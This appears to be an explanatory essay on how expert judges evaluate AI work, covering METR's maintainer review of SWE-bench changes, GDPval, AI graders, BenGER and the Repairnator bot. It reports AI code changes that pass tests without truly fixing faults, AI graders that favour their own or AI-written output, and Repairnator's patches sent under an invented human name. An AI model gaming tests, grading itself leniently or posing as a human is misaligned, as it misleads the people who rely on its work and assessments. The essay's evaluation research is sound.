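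When a doctor checks the AI's work, omissions are probably not safer than false warnings, though Harrabi and colleagues consider them so. A doctor who reads a false warning can look at the artery and dismiss the warning, but a report that omits a narrowing gives the doctor no reason to look. Omissions are safer only if the doctor examines every artery anyway, and then the report saves little time. Harrabi and colleagues partly concede this point when they suggest that a lower threshold would suit a screening tool whose warnings a doctor confirms.

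The sample probably made the AI look worse than it would in ordinary practice, because the team deliberately included more patients with narrowed or blocked arteries than the hospital normally sees. An AI whose errors are mostly missed disease has more opportunities to make them in such a sample.

The AI also did better against measurements than with the judges. Two cardiologists used software to measure narrowings in 662 examinations, and a third settled large disagreements. The AI's estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points, compared with 19.0 for the original clinical reports, which also missed about half of the serious narrowings. The two results are compatible because the AI's numerical estimate can be fairly good even when the 50% rule keeps the narrowing out of its report. The judges assessed the videos by eye, as operators usually do, and may have overlooked the same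 narrowings that the clinical reports missed.

### Agreement on the 77 studies read twice

Both judges read 77 of the 288 examinations. They agreed on whether the report was usable in 84% of them, which seems reassuring until one allows for chance. Two judges who each approve nearly everything will usually agree even if they choose their few rejections at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

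$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here it was 0.17, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 81% of the examinations. The judges approved similar shares of reports but mostly disagreed about which ones to reject.

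MYCIN's judges agreed on only 59.1% of prescriptions, with a kappa of roughly 0.18, so their agreement beyond chance was about the same. Harrabi and colleagues accordingly describe their usability rates as "reader dependent" and plan a larger study with more judges. The AI's 12-point deficit is too large to be sampling error among the reports. But the two judges came from one hospital and rarely rejected the same report, so another pair could have found a noticeably larger or smaller deficit.

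## Code changes reviewed by project maintainers

Software developers can often score a code change with automated tests, so evaluators can measure how often an expert's verdict agrees with the automated score for the same change. Judges in blind medical comparisons rarely have such a score to compare with their verdicts.

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by sending a pull request, a set of edits with a short explanation. A maintainer, one of the developers responsible for the project, reads it and then merges it into the official code, asks for changes, or closes it. Because maintainers already accept and reject other people's work every day, evaluators can use them as judges without inventing a task.

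SWE-bench Verified grades code changes with hidden tests instead of maintainer review. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, there are two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after the change, which indicates that the fault is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, which indicates that the change has not broken anything else the tests cover. A change that passes both sets counts as correct even if it is badly written or ignores the project's conventions.

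### Four maintainers and 343 changes

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the tests with maintainers' verdicts. Parker Whitfill and three colleagues wrote it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The AI changes came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and four of Anthropic's Claude models.

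The maintainers reviewed 296 AI changes. Based on METR's counts for each model, 265 of these appear to have passed the tests and 31 to have failed. The failing changes were included only to check the tests. For a human baseline, METR added 47 of the original human fixes, chosen at random. The projects had already merged all 47, and all pass the tests.

METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub, where they normally work. They were masked judges, who knew that people had written some of the changes but not which ones. (The maintainers who received fixes from the repair program Repairnator under a human name were unaware judges.) METR paid its reviewers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, which gave them a reason not to approve changes carelessly.

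A maintainer either accepted each change or requested revisions, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the change was to being ready to merge. Maintainers saw the same fault in several rounds of review, each time with a different solver's fix, which could have made them stricter or more lenient over time. METR checked for this and found almost no difference between earlier and later rounds.

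### Test scores and acceptance rates

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. For the AI changes, the acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points lower than the test score. When METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate, the gap shrank to 24.2 points. The test scores needed no such correction because the human changes had passed every test.

The averages behind these gaps follow from the gaps themselves. If $A$ is the average test score and $M$ the average acceptance rate, both in percent, then

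$$A - M = 34.9, \qquad A - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2.$$

Solving these gives a test score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after dividing by the baseline. METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected, so the maintainers must have accepted about 40% of the AI changes that passed.

Reports of the study differ because only some use figures adjusted for the baseline. LeadDev, an outlet for software engineers, writes that maintainers would reject between half and two thirds of the test-passing changes, depending on the model, which fits the unadjusted rates. METR writes in its summary that maintainers would not merge "roughly half", even after adjusting for the baseline. The averages imply about 42%, so "roughly half" is a little high.

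Dividing by the baseline is meant to remove the effect of strict or inconsistent judging. All 47 human changes had once been good enough to merge, yet the maintainers rejected 32% of them. If they are equally likely to reject a good AI change, a model that produced only good changes would have an acceptance rate of 68%, which becomes 100% when divided by the 68% baseline. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets 34/68, or 50%.

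Dividing by the baseline assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted one bad change in ten, about 51% of the AI's test-passing changes would be good, instead of the 58% that the division gives. The division corrects for good changes that maintainers reject but not for bad changes that they accept, which make the weaker solver look better than it is.

Most of the rejected human changes seem to have been close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being fit to merge, and they rated about 85% of the changes as at least 80% of the way there. METR repeated the comparison using 80% as the standard for acceptance. The gap between the AI's test scores and its acceptance rates was then 23.8 points before dividing by the new baseline, which works out to about 18 points after. Some of the original gap therefore came from strict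 reviewing, but most of it remained under the looser standard.

### How uncertain the human baseline is

A baseline from only 47 changes is imprecise. If the maintainers accepted 32 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to 81%. The table shows how much this imprecision affects the result for a model with a 34% acceptance rate and the average gap between test scores and relative acceptance.

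| Human baseline | Relative acceptance of a model at 34% | Average gap to the test score |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 62% | 16 points |
| 68% | 50% | 24 points |
| 81% | 42% | 30 points |

METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. METR's standard error of 2.7 points implies a 95% interval of about 19 to 30 points for the average gap. Including the baseline's uncertainty widens this to about 16 to 33 points. There is little doubt that a gap exists, because the baseline would have to be about 40% to remove it, meaning maintainers would have accepted 19 of the 47 human changes instead of 32.

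The maintainers reviewed only half of the human changes to save time. Reviewing the rest would have narrowed the interval for the baseline to about 59–77%. That would probably have been a better use of their time than reviewing another model's changes, because every model's relative acceptance depends on the baseline.

More human changes would not have made up for having only four maintainers as judges. The gap after dividing was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the large pytest gap could mean that the AI models did worse on that project or that its maintainer was unusually strict. A separate baseline for each project could help distinguish these explanations, but the 47 human changes average only about 16 per project.

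METR also divided the scikit-learn changes between two maintainers rather than having both review the same ones, so the study has no measure of agreement between maintainers, such as Cohen's kappa. MYCIN's judges and the Montreal cardiologists agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. If maintainers agree no more often than that, a different four could have produced noticeably different acceptance rates.

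### Reasons for rejection

METR asked the maintainers to choose among three reasons for rejecting a change: it failed to fix the fault or contained a bug, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.

The tests were never meant to detect poor code quality. A failure to fix the fault is more serious, because the code had passed the tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* (2026) quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, so maintainers' taste in code does not fully explain the gap.

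The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the fault. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected changes passed the tests and were rejected only for quality, where the older model's would have failed the tests. The acceptance rate doesn't show this progress because it counts all rejections the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

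Tests can also fail a good change, as they did when they required a function named `get_annotation`. According to OpenAI, this happens because developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with the contributor, not to judge every possible fix.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 faults, and found a valid fix for only one fault. That is reassuring, but the sample was small and METR did not choose it at random. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. If maintainers would accept 19% of the changes that fail the tests, the 24.2-point gap would fall to about 12 points.

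### The weaker finding about progress

Test scores also rose faster than acceptance rates between the oldest model, from mid-2024, and the newest, from September 2025. After adjustment by dividing by the baseline, the difference in growth was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twelve, and METR calls the evidence weak.

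The finding depends heavily on which models and projects are included. Without GPT-5, which did not set a record on the benchmark when it was released, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

Test scores could reliably rise by more points per year than acceptance rates without maintainers becoming harder to satisfy or passing changes getting worse. If maintainers always accept 40% of the changes that pass the tests, a rise in the test score from 30% to 60% raises the acceptance rate from 12% to 24%, and the gap grows from 18 to 36 points. METR's figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and undivided acceptance rates by about 12.5. Test scores averaged 58% and acceptance rates 23%, so acceptance rates grew slightly faster relative to their average.

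METR also converted both measures into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

| Model | AI changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
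| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR's chart lists the average difference between the two horizons as 27.5 hours, but the unit must be minutes, since the largest difference in the table is 42 minutes. The individual values are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks take a person similar amounts of time, so METR had to extrapolate to find the task length at which a model would succeed half the time.

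METR also seems to have calculated the maintainer horizons from acceptance rates that it had not divided by the human baseline. If so, the standard is hard to meet, because maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. A model with a 50% acceptance rate would have a rate of 74% relative to the human baseline. Using relative rates would lengthen the horizons and shrink the sixfold difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

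### An unequal contest

METR warns against reading the study as a fair contest between AI and human programmers. Each model had one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors can usually revise a change in response to a maintainer's comments, so many of the human changes had probably gone through several rounds of review. The Montreal angiography study had a similar imbalance. Maintainers could resolve many of the complaints about code quality with a single comment each, and METR expects that better instructions to the models would also prevent a good number of them.

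Two of METR's decisions helped the AI. It removed leftover debugging files from the models' changes, and it asked the maintainers not to reject a change for lacking new tests, even though a project would normally require them.

The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automated checks that run on a pull request and flag failed tests or style violations. METR could not run these on the old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. The maintainers may have relied on this and missed bugs, or they may have rejected changes for small faults that the checks would have caught earlier. It is unclear which effect was larger.

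Some maintainers may have recognised the human changes, which were already part of their own projects. AI-written code also has stylistic patterns that could reveal its source. If recognition made maintainers more willing to accept the human changes, it raised the baseline and made the AI look worse. Recognition cannot have decided every case, since maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes. The review form had no question about the likely source of each change, so there is no blinding index to measure how often maintainers could identify it.

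The changes were also small. The human fixes altered about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison, in which METR's own staff reviewed 18 tasks without blinding. The results may not carry over to larger changes, which leave more room for poor design.

### Newer models and changing standards

The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter studies, contains no second maintainer review up to mid-November 2026. The 24-point gap therefore applies to models from 2024 and 2025 and may be well out of date.

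According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, expects such gaps to close quickly. He argues that even a tenfold shortfall does not last long when capabilities double every three to six months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for time horizons, about 3.6 months. At that rate, models would close the sixfold gap between 8 and 50 minutes in nine or ten months. But this assumes that time horizons judged by maintainers grow as fast as those based on automatic scoring, which the March study had too little data to establish.

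The same November report gives public models time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models have improved less clearly on work that needs an expert's judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR's researchers scored AI-designed evaluations and considered none of them useful. The best recent models nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America gives no score for human-designed evaluations, so it is unclear how many of those the researchers would have considered useful.

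In June 2026, the AI company Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says they spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what "mergeable" means in their project. The benchmark grades code with hidden tests and a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the rubric covers style and the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour.

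Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. It concludes that the maintainers would reject the other 86.6% of the model's changes, but this does not follow, because the maintainers wrote the rubric's criteria and did not review the changes. There is also no human baseline for the 13.4%. If other experienced developers scored 40% under the same rubric, the model's relative acceptance would be about one third. A rubric is cheaper to reuse than a panel of maintainers, but it can reject a good solution that its writers did not foresee.

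Maintainers on GitHub now receive many AI-written pull requests, but comparing merge rates is no substitute for a blind study, because AI-written and human-written pull requests are reviewed differently. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-written pull requests get no review, and that AI agents do much of the reviewing when there is any. Human-written pull requests in the same projects are more likely to be reviewed by people alone. A difference in merge rates could therefore come from the reviewing as much as from the code.

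Reviewers who know the source also treat AI code differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey that asked reviewers how willing they were to accept a change without further explanation, once it had passed its automated checks. 146 respondents rated an AI-written refactor (a rewrite meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged) lower than a human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated the AI-written change lower and 39 rated it higher. The questions about AI code always came second and had slightly different wording, so the true effect of knowing the source is probably smaller.

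Some maintainers reject AI code without assessing it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found cases where maintainers closed a pull request only because it looked AI-generated, and others where they refused on principle to review AI code. Not telling maintainers whether AI wrote the code, as METR did, gives some protection against this, but less if they have learned to recognise AI code by its style. METR points out that maintainers' standards for all code may also change as AI writes more of it. The 68% human baseline from March 2026 may no longer apply to newer models, so a study of them would need its own.

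## Professional work compared in blind pairs

The maintainers in METR's study judged one code change at a time and decided whether it was good enough. In GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in September 2025, judges compare two pieces of work on the same task and decide which is better. The result is a pairwise preference, which can differ greatly from an acceptance rate. GDPval covers 44 occupations, from accountants to concierges. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presents it as a way to track how well AI models do economically valuable work.

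### How experts made the tasks

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the roughly five occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned work from their own jobs into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other experts reviewed each task about five times, and the writers revised it between reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and half of these take a professional five hours or more.

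Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* displays one of the public tasks as an example. In it, the sound technician of a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan for five musicians, with icons for the microphones, amplifiers and monitors and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. A grader could check the lists against an answer key, but only someone who knows the work can tell whether a crew could set up the stage from the plan.

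The tasks are more self-contained than most real work. The request contains all the context, the solver gets one attempt, and no task requires phoning a client or using a company's own software. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse.

### Computing the win-or-tie rate

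For the published results, each AI model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times. Three experts from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with the human deliverable, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts saw the request, the reference files and the two deliverables without labels. If $W$, $T$ and $L$ are the numbers of comparisons that the AI wins, ties and loses, then

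$$\text{win-or-tie rate} = \frac{W + T}{W + T + L}.$$

An AI can reach a rate of 50% even when the experts preferred the human's work more often, because the rate counts ties as wins. For example, an AI with 40 wins, 10 ties and 50 losses has a rate of 50%. Counting each tie as half a win would give 45%. Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, notes that the public leaderboard has separate figures for wins alone and for wins plus ties.

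The human deliverable comes from the professional who wrote the task and knew exactly what the request meant. A second professional who had only the request might lose most comparisons with it. Patwardhan and colleagues compared only AI models with this deliverable, so nobody knows what rate another expert would have scored. The human baseline in an acceptance comparison provides such a rate.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored agreement between two graders as 1 if their verdicts matched, 0.5 if only one called a tie, and 0 if they preferred different deliverables. Agreement averaged 70.8%, but much of this could be chance. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked it at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. Chance agreement averages about 59% across the five models with published rates, so the graders did perhaps 12 points better than chance.

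The graders also wrote their reasons, which an AI model sorted into categories. Models most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions, for example by leaving out a required section or delivering the wrong type of file. Graders reported factual errors in 2% to 4% of each model's work. The true rate may be higher, since graders spent just over an hour on a typical comparison and could easily have missed a wrong figure in work that takes a professional most of a day.

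Appearance also affected which work graders preferred. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of its PDFs. A longer prompt with instructions to check how the files looked removed the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. A grader choosing between two correct reports will naturally pick the neater one, but a judge deciding only whether to accept each one might accept both.

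### Preference and acceptance

Suppose an AI and a human each do the same 100 tasks, and experts judge the work in both ways. With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

| Situation | AI's work acceptable | Human's work acceptable | Relative acceptance | Pairs won by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both usually fail | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 80 |
| Both always succeed | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 20 |
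| AI is often better but erratic | 70 | 95 | 0.74 | 60 |

When the AI and the expert both usually fail, the AI wins 80 pairs even though hardly any of its work is usable. It loses 80 pairs when both always succeed, even though all its work is usable. The erratic AI wins most pairs narrowly but fails completely on 30 tasks. It looks like the better choice because the win rate gives a narrow win and a complete failure equal weight.

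GPT-5's results were closest to the second situation. Patwardhan and colleagues took the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's and asked other experts how bad they were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In 23% of the ratings, the expert disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", so about 71% of the losing work was usable. If all the winning work was usable too, GPT-5's acceptance rate was around 82%, compared with a win rate of 39%.

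The 82% is a rough estimate. Nobody checked whether the winning deliverables were acceptable, and some may have beaten human work that was also poor. The rating options mentioned the model and the human by name, so these experts were apparently not blind. They also did not rate the human deliverables on the same scale, so we can't compare the two acceptance rates. Rating both deliverables in every pair as acceptable or not would have allowed that comparison with little extra work, since the graders had already read them.

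Pairs have an advantage when nearly everything is acceptable. Doctors accepted almost all the radiotherapy plans, for example, but strongly preferred one kind. Even if both solvers always succeed, a human who wins 80 of 100 pairs is clearly ahead, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87% for the win rate. Pairs also remove some noise, because both solvers do the same task for the same judge, so an easy task or a strict judge doesn't favour either one. Once AI models beat the human deliverables almost every time, the organisers can replace those deliverables with stronger work and continue the comparison.

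### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate in the original results, at 47.6%. OpenAI's models had improved quickly, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. All of these models are now long out of date.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human's work was therefore judged better than GPT-5.5's in about 15% of comparisons. The score table does not identify the graders, so it is unclear whether they were human experts, as in 2025. It also combines wins and ties, so some of the 84.9% could be work that was only as good as the human's.

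Rates this high may be near the most any solver could get from these graders. If each grader independently picked the worse deliverable 18% of the time, two graders would agree on about 70% of pairs, close to the 2025 agreement rate, and a solver whose work was always better would win only 82%. The real limit is likely higher, because graders probably make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is far better. But differences of two or three points between leading models mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro, which testers found more thorough and accurate than its predecessor, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard GPT-5.5.

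### AI graders in place of experts

Human experts take more than an hour to grade each comparison. The 1,980 comparisons for one model therefore take about 2,000 hours and cost about $80,000 at OpenAI's minimum rate of $40 an hour, while an AI grader can do the same work overnight.

Patwardhan and colleagues built an AI grader from GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, both deliverables and a rubric that experts helped write, and picks the better deliverable. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than human graders agreed with each other. If chance agreement is about 59% here too, the human graders exceeded it by about 12 points and the AI grader by only about seven.

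The AI grader agreed least with human experts on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that AI models favour their own output. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access or a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts and do not consider the AI grader a full substitute.

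GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, drops the human deliverable. It ranks AI models by comparing their work blind with that of other AI models and converts the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Artificial Analysis fixed one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866. On the usual Elo scale, its expected win rate against the fixed model is

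$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(1866-1600)/400}} \approx 0.82.$$

This ranking is useful for choosing between models. But it includes no humans, so a rating of 1866 is not evidence that a model does the work as well as a professional, or even acceptably.

In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) used the 220 public GDPval tasks to measure how much economic value AI models produce per unit of energy. They kept the human experts' deliverables but replaced the human judges with an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which compared each AI deliverable with an expert's without knowing which was which. An AI deliverable earned the full value of the task if it won or tied and nothing if it lost, so every dollar figure in the study depends on the AI judge's verdicts.

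To check these verdicts, human experts judged 32 randomly chosen comparisons involving one model, GLM 5.2. They agreed with the AI judge about whether GLM 5.2 had lost in 23 of them, or 71.9%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 84%. Chance alone would produce roughly 51% agreement, so the AI judge could be nearly as good as a human grader or barely better than chance. OpenAI's human graders agreed with each other at a similar rate, 70.8%, but that figure counts ties differently and covers different models.

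Zeinali and colleagues also had two other AI models repeat the judging. In 73% to 79% of cases, pairs of AI judges agreed on whether the AI had lost. This agreement is weaker support than agreement with people, because AI models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. For instance, they might all accept a confidently worded legal memo that cites a repealed statute.

An AI judge may also examine the work less fully than an expert would. The judge in this study saw at most 48 pages of each deliverable as images and read program code without running it, whereas an accountant can open a spreadsheet, change an input and see whether the totals update. The greatest loss in using an AI judge is the direct evidence of what a profession values, which professionals provide when they prefer an AI's work to a colleague's without knowing its source. An AI judge's verdict is only a prediction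 of their preference, and someone has to keep checking that prediction as models and tasks change.

The choice of human solver can matter as much as the judge. Zeinali and colleagues also compared GLM 5.2's deliverables with those of experts who had worked with AI, using two of Anthropic's Claude models. GLM 5.2 matched or beat these only about half as often as it did the work of experts without AI. Its own work was the same in both comparisons, which illustrates why Zeinali and colleagues state that comparison with an expert's deliverable does not establish absolute quality.

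### German law answers by humans, AI and both

In *BenGER*, a benchmark for German law, reviewers graded each answer on its own, so the results include both an average grade and a pass rate. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 new exam cases for the benchmark in civil, criminal and public law. Solvers must identify the relevant legal rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and reach a conclusion. Human participants had two hours per case and could use statutes, legal databases and the internet. In one of two randomly assigned conditions, they could also use any AI model they liked.

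For each case, the organisers picked one answer by a human alone, one by a human with AI and one by AI alone, making 45 answers in total. Three reviewers graded each answer out of 100 without knowing its source. They had a model solution and a detailed rubric, and were told to give credit for other defensible solutions. The case's author also graded each answer, but not blind. An answer needs 50 points to pass, equivalent to the lowest passing grade in German state law exams, so the pass rate is an acceptance rate.

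The figures below combine all four reviews of each answer. The averages for AI alone come from adding up the results that Nagl and colleagues report for each model.

| Solver | Average grade | Pass rate | Relative acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 50.7 | 63.3% | 1.00 |
| Human with AI | 65.4 | 86.7% | 1.37 |
| AI alone, 11 models | 52.1 | 58.3% | 0.92 |
| AI alone, four leading commercial models | 65.5 | 87.5% | 1.38 |

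The average for AI alone combines models with very different results. Llama 4 and an older Qwen model failed all 16 of their reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all eight of its own. The four leading commercial models did about as well as the humans with AI, but they wrote only six of the answers. The finding that AI does slightly worse than humans at German law applies to this mix of models and is of little use for choosing a particular one.

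The human baseline was also fairly low. Of the 33 participants, 14 were law students, seven were graduates, seven were legal trainees and five had no legal training. The organisers chose participants of middling expertise within this group for the graded answers. Practising lawyers would probably have passed more often, which would have lowered the AI's acceptance rate relative to the humans'.

In the blind reviews alone, humans with AI scored 13.6 points higher than humans without it, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.2 to 29.5) includes zero. An AI judge that graded all 220 human answers found a similar gap of 15.7 points, with an interval of 9.6 to 22.4. Together, these results are fairly convincing evidence that AI help raises scores, but the more precise estimate comes from the AI judge.

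### Agreement among the law reviewers

The highest and lowest of the three blind grades for an answer differed by 23.9 points on average, more than the gap between humans with and without AI. Such disagreement between graders is normal in German law. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams, and the top and bottom grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average on an 18-point scale. The average grade for humans working without AI was within a point of the pass mark, so slightly stricter reviewers could have failed many more of their answers.

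The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in grades comes from real differences between answers, with 1 meaning all of it. It was 0.63 for a single reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three, which is a good reason to use several judges per solution. For a single reviewer, it was only 0.46 on answers by humans with AI, compared with 0.71 for humans alone and 0.69 for AI alone. This may be partly because the answers by humans with AI were more alike in quality, leaving fewer real differences to detect.

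Nagl and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge could replace one of their five blind reviewers. For each reviewer, they checked whether the AI's grades were about as close to the other reviewers' grades as that reviewer's own were. GPT-5.4-mini, their main AI judge, met this standard for three of the five reviewers on human-written answers and for none on AI-written ones. Its agreement with the human reviewers on who had passed (Cohen's kappa) was 0.60 for human-written answers and 0.40 for AI-written ones.

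All six AI judges did worse on the replacement test when AI had written the answers, and the more lenient judges graded those answers 6 to 18 points higher than the human reviewers did. The study had only 15 AI-written answers, half as many as human-written ones, which makes the test harder to pass. Even so, an AI judge that is too generous to AI work could make an AI system look equal to human experts when the experts are still better.

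## Keeping the judge blind

MYCIN's last evaluation used unaware judges, while the Cedars-Sinai heart trial and METR's study used masked ones, who knew that AI was involved.

An unaware judge does not know AI is involved, so cannot hold it to a different standard. A masked judge can try to guess the source and treat the work accordingly, but has agreed to the test. An unaware judge has no chance to refuse, as a cardiologist might if they knew what a trial was for and did not want to help replace sonographers.

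*AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly harmless example of using judges who don't know that AI is involved. People with this disorder are distressed by flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. In treatment they face feared situations in order from easy to hard, and the ordered list is called an exposure hierarchy. Three psychologists rated 90 hierarchies for invented patients, 72 written by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 18 by specialists. The researchers told the psychologists that trainees had written all the hierarchies, and revealed the truth only after the ratings were finished. The hospital's ethics board had decided that the study was not human-subjects research and needed no approval. The three judges are also co-authors, so they presumably did not mind being misled, but organisers cannot assume the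 same of strangers.

A cover story can also shift the judge's standard. A specialist who thinks a trainee wrote something may mark it generously. On each of the five rating scales, at least 95% of the scores were 4 or 5 out of 5, which left little room for either source to score higher. The tasks may have been easy, but describing the writers as colleagues would have ruled out leniency toward trainees as the reason for the high scores.

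It is also becoming harder to keep judges unaware that AI is involved. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, asked eight urologists whether a human or an AI had written each of 60 research abstracts. The urologists attributed 38% of the human-written abstracts to AI. They knew some of the abstracts were AI-written, but judges who have been told nothing about AI may well have similar suspicions. Organisers can check by asking judges, before revealing anything, whether they suspected AI. If many did, the organisers have in effect used masked judges without their consent.

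One compromise is to ask experts well in advance whether they would join an experiment, and explain the details only after it ends. This lets them refuse, and by the time the work arrives they may not be thinking about AI.

### Repairnator and the invented Luc Esape

The developers who judged Repairnator's work had not agreed to take part in a study. Repairnator was a program that watched public Java projects for failed tests and tried to write a fix, or patch, before the developers did. In *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator*, Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2018) describe submitting its patches under the name of Luc Esape, an invented software engineer with a profile picture. They cite earlier research in which developers accepted contributions from bots less readily than identical ones from people.

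In 2017 Repairnator found 15 patches in 3,551 attempts, all of them too late or too poor to submit. Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2019), in *Repairnator patches programs automatically*, report that it drafted 102 patches over the next six months. They sent 12 to developers, who merged five. In the first success, Repairnator detected a failure at 1:08 p.m. and produced a patch ten minutes later. A team member checked it, and the developer merged it at 2:10 p.m. with thanks.

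Five out of 12 is an acceptance rate of 42%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 68%. There is no human baseline, so nobody knows how often the same projects would have merged patches from a real junior developer they had never met. The other seven patches were not all rejected. Some project owners never replied, and others asked for changes the program could not make.

A team member also screened the program's patches, forwarding only those that looked like human fixes and not "artificial, convoluted or surprising code". This protected the disguise, but it probably also removed some bad patches, so the 42% applies to the program and its human filter together. The experiment doesn't show whether the disguise was necessary. Sending half the patches under a bot's name would have tested that, though 12 patches were too few to detect anything but a huge difference.

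Monperrus and colleagues later disclosed Luc's identity on each pull request, "for sake of ethics", but by then it was too late for the developers to decline the experiment. The disguise had also caused a legal problem. One project could accept code only from people who had signed a contributor licence agreement, which sets out the rights to the code. This puzzled the team, since a bot cannot sign anything, and they asked who would own a bot's contribution. The developer eventually thanked Luc for "going through the Eclipse process", so somebody must have completed it, but neither paper explains in whose name. Signing in a false name would be more serious than taking a few minutes of a volunteer's time.

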